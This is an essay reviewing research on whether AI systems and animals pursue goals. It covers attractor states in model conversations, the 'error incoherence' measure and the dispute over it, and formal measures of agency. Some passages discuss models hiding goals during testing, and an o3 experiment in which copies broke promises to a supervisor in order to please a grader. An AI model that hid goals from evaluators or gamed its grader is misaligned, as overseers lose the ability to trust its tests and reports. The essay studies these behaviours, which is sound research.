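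Anthropic found that when the copies could end the conversation whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual stage. This resembles the test for a system that circles, which is to give it a way to stop and see whether it keeps going. If the copies had been steering towards bliss, they would have had a reason to continue. They seem to have reached bliss in the other conversations because they had no way to leave.

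The result isn't decisive, because a model might want such a state without foreseeing that the conversation was heading there. A second test would be to block the route to that state, for example by banning emoji and spiritual vocabulary. Copies pursuing the state should look for another way to reach it, while copies that only drift should settle somewhere else.

Individual messages may still serve a goal, such as being a warm and interested partner. A conversation could then end in bliss without the copies aiming for it, just as drivers who all want to get home can create a traffic jam that none of them wants. In that case, the attractor would be enough to predict where the copies end up. Calling it their goal would also imply that they try to get there, and the conversations they were free to leave suggest that they don't.

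### Measuring how errors vary

In these conversations, different starting points led to similar endings. A model can also reach different endings when run repeatedly from the same starting point. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to study how models fail. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake on every attempt, whereas a model that isn't pursuing anything consistently should make different ones.

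They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a question has two possible answers, with a right answer scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the model is right in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its average score is *p* and its average squared error is 1 − *p*. Of that error, (1 − *p*)² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so variance makes up a fraction *p* of the error.

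| How often the model is right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model that gives the same, correct answer on 90% of its attempts has a higher error incoherence than one that does no better than a coin toss. This is because the measure concerns only the errors, and this model's few errors are departures from what it normally does. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaves erratically overall.

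With many questions, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error, and the result is no longer the same as the share of right answers. For example, two models can each be right half the time on the same ten questions but get different scores. One has fixed gaps or misconceptions, so it always gets the same five right and the other five wrong. It has no variance and scores 0. The other is unreliable on every question, answering each correctly on half its attempts, and scores 0.5.

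### Longer reasoning, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included difficult science and general-knowledge questions, bugs to fix in real software, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In one example, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about disconnection on almost every attempt. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a logarithmic version of the measure, but squared error gave similar results.

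The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors varied between attempts. This held for every task and every one of these models. It could partly be because models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Both were right about equally often, but error incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts.

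This rules out question difficulty as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning scatters the answers. A model that is already split between two answers may also reason for longer. When the researchers told models to reason more, error incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. So telling a model to reason longer doesn't have the same result as the model doing so on its own, and a split between answers would explain the difference.

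Averaging several attempts also helps, because it reduces the variance without changing the bias. If bias² and variance are both 0.25, averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 0.0625, and error incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.2. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Model size had no consistent effect on error incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all kinds of questions, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more coherent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, while Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest ones. All these models are now more than a year old, and later ones may behave differently.

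The researchers also built a case where they knew the exact goal. They recorded the steps a simple program took towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function of four variables. They trained small language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million adjustable numbers, to predict the program's next step, then let each model run on its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting positions.

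Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so error incoherence rose with size. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Unlike in the other experiments, the scatter here came from the different starting positions, because repeated attempts from the same position always gave the same prediction. In terms of attractors, the larger models' paths ended around a point close to the true minimum, but not all in the same place.

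### The dispute over "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they are likely to fail inconsistently rather than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. In a blog post about the paper, they compare such failures to industrial accidents, and imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. They add that a model may still consistently pursue a bad goal that its developers trained into it by mistake, and that research on this problem therefore becomes relatively more important.

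*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that incoherence may rise with the length of a task but objects to much of the rest of the paper. It mainly objects to the paper's use of the word "incoherent", which in ordinary English describes an agent that can't carry out a plan. Under the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong. The critic sees no reason to find such a model reassuring. The definition also counts a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gives the same answer.

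One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the measure. The revised paper uses "error incoherence". Other studies use "coherence" differently. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probability judgements fit together. If a model puts the chance of rain at 40%, and the chance that a match is cancelled at 50% if it rains and 10% if it doesn't, it should put the overall chance of cancellation at 26% (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1). The two most coherent of the study's seven models reasoned the least, and reasoning length did not predict coherence. This doesn't contradict the finding about errors, because a model could give the same inconsistent set of probabilities every time.

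The critic also argues that the results on size are mixed and, if anything, suggest the opposite. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that error incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings, but those two are the models trained to imitate an optimizer and a 2023 survey of people's opinions. The critic's description is more accurate for language models doing ordinary tasks. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy writing in the blog post, which the authors have since revised, but defended the paper. He pointed out that a larger model does not reliably make more consistent errors, and that the effect of task length is very robust.

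They disagree most about what the measure shows about dangerous goals. The critic objects that the paper ignores models that hide a goal during testing. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. He also thinks the nearly perfect model in the critic's example really would be safer, because any unwanted goal it pursued would differ from one occasion to the next. His answer about hidden goals works only if the tests include situations in which the model acts on its goal, because there is no bias to measure if it behaves well throughout the tests.

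The experiment on o3 by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues shows how the measure can miss a goal even when the model acts on it. If keeping the promise to the supervisor counts as the right answer, then late in reward training the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task was right in only 13% of runs, so its error incoherence is 0.13. The copy taught that the grader rewarded honesty was right in 91%, which gives 0.91. Both copies seem to have been trying to please the grader, yet judged by these scores, the first looks like a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and the second like a well-meaning model with occasional lapses. The researchers could see the common goal only because they had changed what the copies believed about the grader, and running either copy repeatedly on the same task would not have revealed it.

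## Attempts to measure goal-directedness on one scale

Error incoherence measures how consistently a system fails. Several researchers have instead tried to measure how far a system pursues a goal, in a way that would apply equally to a thermostat, a mouse and a language model. Most of these researchers start from Dennett's intentional stance.

### Goals as predictions

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires the physical stance. From the intentional stance, we work out what a rational agent in its situation ought to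 believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by assuming that it has them, and that only the success of the predictions can confirm this. He finds that this strategy works on people, most animals, chess computers and even lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

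If assigning a goal helps to predict even lightning, we need a way to tell when it adds anything. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", which requires a goal to unite a set of behaviours that no single mechanism covers. An animal's desire for food meets the condition, because the animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those behaviours. A thermostat fails, because one mechanism covers everything that its supposed goal would explain. *E. coli* probably fails too, since the pathway from receptor to flagella accounts for its whole climb up a chemical gradient.

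### Any behaviour fits some goal

It is tempting to define a goal-directed system as one that maximises a utility function. Mathematical theorems show that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will, under certain conditions, accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Some AI safety researchers took such "coherence arguments" as a reason to expect advanced AI to be goal-directed. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the field, disagreed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's argument:

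1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So the fact that a system maximises some utility function does not imply that it is goal-directed.

A familiar difficulty is that an observer can choose the utility function after seeing the behavior. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a simple way to do this, which is to rate what the system did above everything else it could have done. Suppose a machine presses one of two buttons at random, ten times. There are 1,024 possible sequences. If we give a utility of 1 to the sequence that occurred and 0 to the other 1,023, the machine has achieved the highest possible utility.

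But this function could only be written down after the tenth press, and it doesn't predict the eleventh. Shah's argument therefore refutes the definition of a goal as any utility function that fits the behaviour, but not Dennett's requirement that a goal should predict behaviour.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments still imply a force pushing systems towards goal-directedness, which means consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. This could well be true of systems that developers train on outcomes, since training would weed out those that keep returning to where they started. But the claim is about what systems will become, so it doesn't help measure a system that already exists.

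### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. The observer compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system tends to do what serves it best. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behaviour under the device explanations, and *G* its probability under the agent explanations. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives:

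probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D)

A falling stone counts as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well without searching ahead. Describing the network's rule would take an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short, so the agent explanation is much better.

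The researchers tried the calculation on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. The device explanations predicted each move from the previous move and what was in front of the triangle. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which gives 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible rules. The agent explanations had only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes.

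| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | Agent, if goals may change | Over 100 trillion to 1 |
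| Made 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The odds measure how strong the evidence is, not how goal-directed the triangle is. The clumsy journey scored higher than the direct one, probably because it gave the observer more moves to judge. Another weakness is that the calculation compares only two explanations and leaves out chance. If all four moves are equally likely, chance predicts the 100 moves of the random walk about 20 times better than the device explanation does.

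Shah's objection does not apply to the test because the list of goals did not include "make exactly these moves". In a more general version, the observer considers every goal that a computer program could describe and halves a goal's weight for each extra bit in its program, so a goal that spells out every move gets very little weight.

The problem with this version is that the devices include a fairly short program that works out the best moves for any goal, so every agent can be explained as a device for a small fixed penalty, however long we watch it. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the computing time they use. But agent explanations aren't penalised for the time their planning takes, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose reducing the agents' weights to compensate. They accept that the answer depends on adjustments like these, and describe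 it as a subjective probability that reflects what the observer already knows and assumes.

Their definition of "agent" is also much looser than the belief and desire criteria used for animals. A network that only stored a good reply to every position would count as an agent if its goal were easier to state than its replies. A rat that presses a lever out of habit might also count, as long as it still wants the food.

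### Better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with random guessing instead of with a device. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness. For a given goal, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take one level of success at the goal, such as reaching a piece of cheese 80% of the time.
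2. Of all the policies with that level of success, pick the most random. The prediction then assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence.
3. Do this for every possible level of success, and keep the policy that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would get.

In the simplest case, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and makes a single move. If it goes to the cheese with probability *p*, the gain over chance is:

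gain = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

For a mouse that gets it right 90% of the time, this is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) + 0.693, or about 0.37. The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Gain over chance (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
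| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident, though they mention that results worse than chance could be given negative scores.

The gains add up over decisions. A mouse that makes ten such choices and gets 80% of them right scores 1.9, while a mouse that makes one perfect choice scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues read the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal rather than acting at random, and a longer task provides more evidence. Comparing the raw scores of a bacterium and a chess player would therefore be misleading.

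The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a grid to a goal square next to a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the goal area, the best policy's score for that goal fell, because more policies could now succeed. But the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. When the researchers used an algorithm to find the best-fitting goal, the score stayed higher, as if the goal had been only those squares. This makes the score awkward for goals that are ranges, because a system whose goal is any temperature between 19 and 21 degrees should score lower than one whose goal is exactly 20, even if both always succeed.

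MacDermott and colleagues limit what a goal can be about so that their measure isn't trivial. If a goal can concern only whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can prefer to get it, prefer not to, or be indifferent. If the goal could concern the mouse's own movements, any mouse that always did the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

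Someone still has to choose the right goal to measure. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, a network that only ran to the right would score well for reaching the coin. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour in familiar conditions, and suggest that changing the conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones. Calculating the score also requires trying other policies in the same environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour is not enough.

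### One behaviour, three explanations

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might have a poor sense of smell or only a mild interest in cheese. Everitt and colleagues tried to separate ability from motivation in language models by measuring ability first. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone can never separate the two.

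They split a person's policy into a reward function, which says what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes all the person's limits, biases and mistakes:

policy = planner(reward function)

An observer sees only an agent's policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, if only because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy anyway. For example, if a woman buys a lottery ticket every Friday, at least three explanations fit her behavior.

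| Explanation | Value of buying | Value of not buying | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rational agent with a goal | 1 | 0 | She takes the option with the higher value |
| An anti-rational agent with the opposite goal | −1 | 0 | She takes the option with the lower value |
| A fixed rule with no goal | 0 | 0 | She buys a ticket on Fridays, whatever the values |

Watching her for longer won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and one can extend all three explanations to cover every situation.

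Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, and a program that already has the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three explanations in the table. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible. A realistic explanation needs much more detail. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a full account would have to include how much more and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer, but don't prove it. They do show that simplicity can't distinguish a realistic explanation from one in which both the person's wants and their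 way of choosing are reversed.

The maximum entropy score has the same limitation, since it is equal for a mouse that seeks cheese and one that avoids it. The devaluation test also has this limitation in principle. When rats press a lever less for a food that made them ill, we conclude that they want the food less, but an anti-rational rat would also press less if it had come to want the food more.

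We can dismiss that rat, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the assumption that rules it out comes from the observer and not from the rat's behaviour. They call such assumptions "normative" because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want, but the agreement is incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

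The theorem also applies only to behaviour. Manusky and colleagues reduced activity in part of a mouse's striatum, and the mouse began to respond to devaluation. This result is evidence about how the mouse chooses, which an observer who sees only its policy has to assume.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

A cruder way to compare very different systems is to ask people to rank them. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) did this to test what he called the "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He recruited 14 acquaintances who had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations, 60 in all. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

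Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his theory, and nobody ranked the same list for both qualities. The entries that people judged more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. This held among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models. People also ranked AI models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The result is only suggestive, as Sohl-Dickstein says. The group was small and its members had similar backgrounds. They largely agreed on the rankings for intelligence, but their rankings for coherence often differed widely. He also points out that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand less of its behavior.

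The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. They describe coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how little the behaviour undermines itself. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thinks that these mix at least two different ideas. By Shah's argument, the first description, taken literally, should give all 60 entries full marks, so the participants must have had their own views about which utility functions were reasonable.

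Even if the pattern is real, a less coherent system can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. A system with an ability of 10 that applies half of it coherently has an effectiveness of 5, while one with an ability of 100 that applies a fifth has an effectiveness of 20. He also proposed replacing opinions with objective measures, and Anthropic describes the later work on error incoherence as a step in that direction.

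### Does the answer depend on the observer?

In each of these attempts, the observer chose something that affected the result, such as a list of goals, a variable or a meaning of "coherent". Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer:

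- **Boundary:** when someone uses a stick to feel the way, the stick could be part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action:** whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model.
- **Goal:** a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- **Adaptation:** a fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts in one sense, but the policy itself never changes, so in another sense it does not.

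Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, by analogy with physics. They have not yet defined it mathematically or proved their claim. Their examples are convincing, but calling the choices arbitrary goes too far. A train's speed also depends on the reference frame, but it has a definite value once we choose the ground as the frame. Some frames also lead to better predictions than others, which Abel and colleagues suggest could be a way to choose between them. Someone who believed that the broken thermostat aimed at 20 degrees would expect it to counteract a draught from an open window, and could check whether it does.

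*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its examples is a mouse that searches a grid for cheese when there isn't any. Every route is equally good, so the mouse's maximum entropy score is 0, the same as for a mouse that wanders at random. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes a score of 0 to mean that the mouse has no goal, but not of MacDermott and colleagues, who say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

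Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want the cheese now or be content to have it later. We can always describe a goal more finely, so no list of descriptions is complete. An experimenter can still decide between any two of them. Rescorla's rats cut back on the one action that had earned the devalued food, so they were working for that particular food and not for food in general. Such experiments support claims that an animal has one goal rather than another. These claims can be objectively true or false, although they don't provide an absolute measure of goal-directedness.

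Other agents complicate the calculation further. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents, without first assuming that each agent has a goal inside it. They accept that the existing measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers are open about their assumptions.

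### Looking inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the idea that agency depends on a frame, because agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They argue that behaviour is a poor guide anyway. The best poker player at the table can lose through bad luck, and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They propose looking at how a system processes information, and distinguish three classes:

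| Class | How the system processes information | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | It reacts to its input and has no memory | A simple reflex |
| II | Its response can also depend on past inputs, but by a rule that never changes | An electronic filter that smooths a signal |
| III | Its own activity changes the rule | Systems that adapt themselves |

Kagan and colleagues hold that only systems in the third class can be agents, though not all of them are. Researchers can measure a system's class without attributing any goal to it, but applying the classification still depends on the observer's choices. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch the heating fully on or off, in the second. This may be justified, because a thermostat with separate switching points at 19 and 21 degrees has to keep track of whether the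 heating is on.

*E. coli* is harder to classify. We could treat the methyl groups on its receptors as a memory that a fixed rule uses, which puts the cell in the second class, or as changes to the rule itself, which puts it in the third. Abel and colleagues would expect this disagreement. The trained Sokoban network poses the same problem. Its weights no longer change, so on a strict reading it belongs to the second class and can't be an agent, although it makes plans and uses them to choose its moves.

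Looking inside a network doesn't always reveal a goal, either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment is weak support for that conclusion, because many different sets of weights can do the same job, and it is doubtful that a network sorting points into two groups has a goal at all. The researchers who found plans in the Sokoban network looked at its activity during play rather than its raw weights.

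### Agency in biology

Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* describes how biologists are divided over whether agency is a useful concept. In a 2025 critique, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". They argue that the concept either renames something biologists already study or suggests a mysterious power like the "vital force" of the eighteenth century. Okasha has similar doubts and thinks "agency" is often just a fancy word for an organism's ability to respond in different ways.

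Sonia Sultan, a biologist whose work they criticise, replies that they have misunderstood it. Sultan and colleagues define agency as an organism's capacity to help keep itself alive and working by regulating its structure and activities as conditions change. It requires no conscious wishes or intentions, and they consider it testable. They argue that it draws attention to what gene-based explanations leave out, such as how organisms interact with their surroundings. An organism's behaviour can also affect its evolution. For example, if a group of animals takes to a new food, natural selection may begin to favour different traits.

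DiFrisco and Gawne are right that "because of its agency" explains nothing, but a named goal can be used to predict behaviour. The essay gives the example of a hare fleeing from a fox. If the hare is trying to escape, it should choose another route when its usual one is blocked and stop running once the fox has gone. DiFrisco could accept this and still regard the hare's "decision" as shorthand for the mechanism that produces its behaviour. Researchers can look for the mechanism and also test the goal, so the two descriptions need not compete.

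Sultan's definition is too broad for that second task. It covers almost every living thing, and it applies equally to a rat that presses a lever because it wants the food and to one that presses out of habit. Henry Potter, who works on a scientific theory of agency with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, wants to develop measures of several dimensions of agency. *E. coli* regulates itself and stays alive but doesn't plan, while the Sokoban network plans but does nothing to keep itself running. Ranking the two on one scale would require deciding how much each ability counts.
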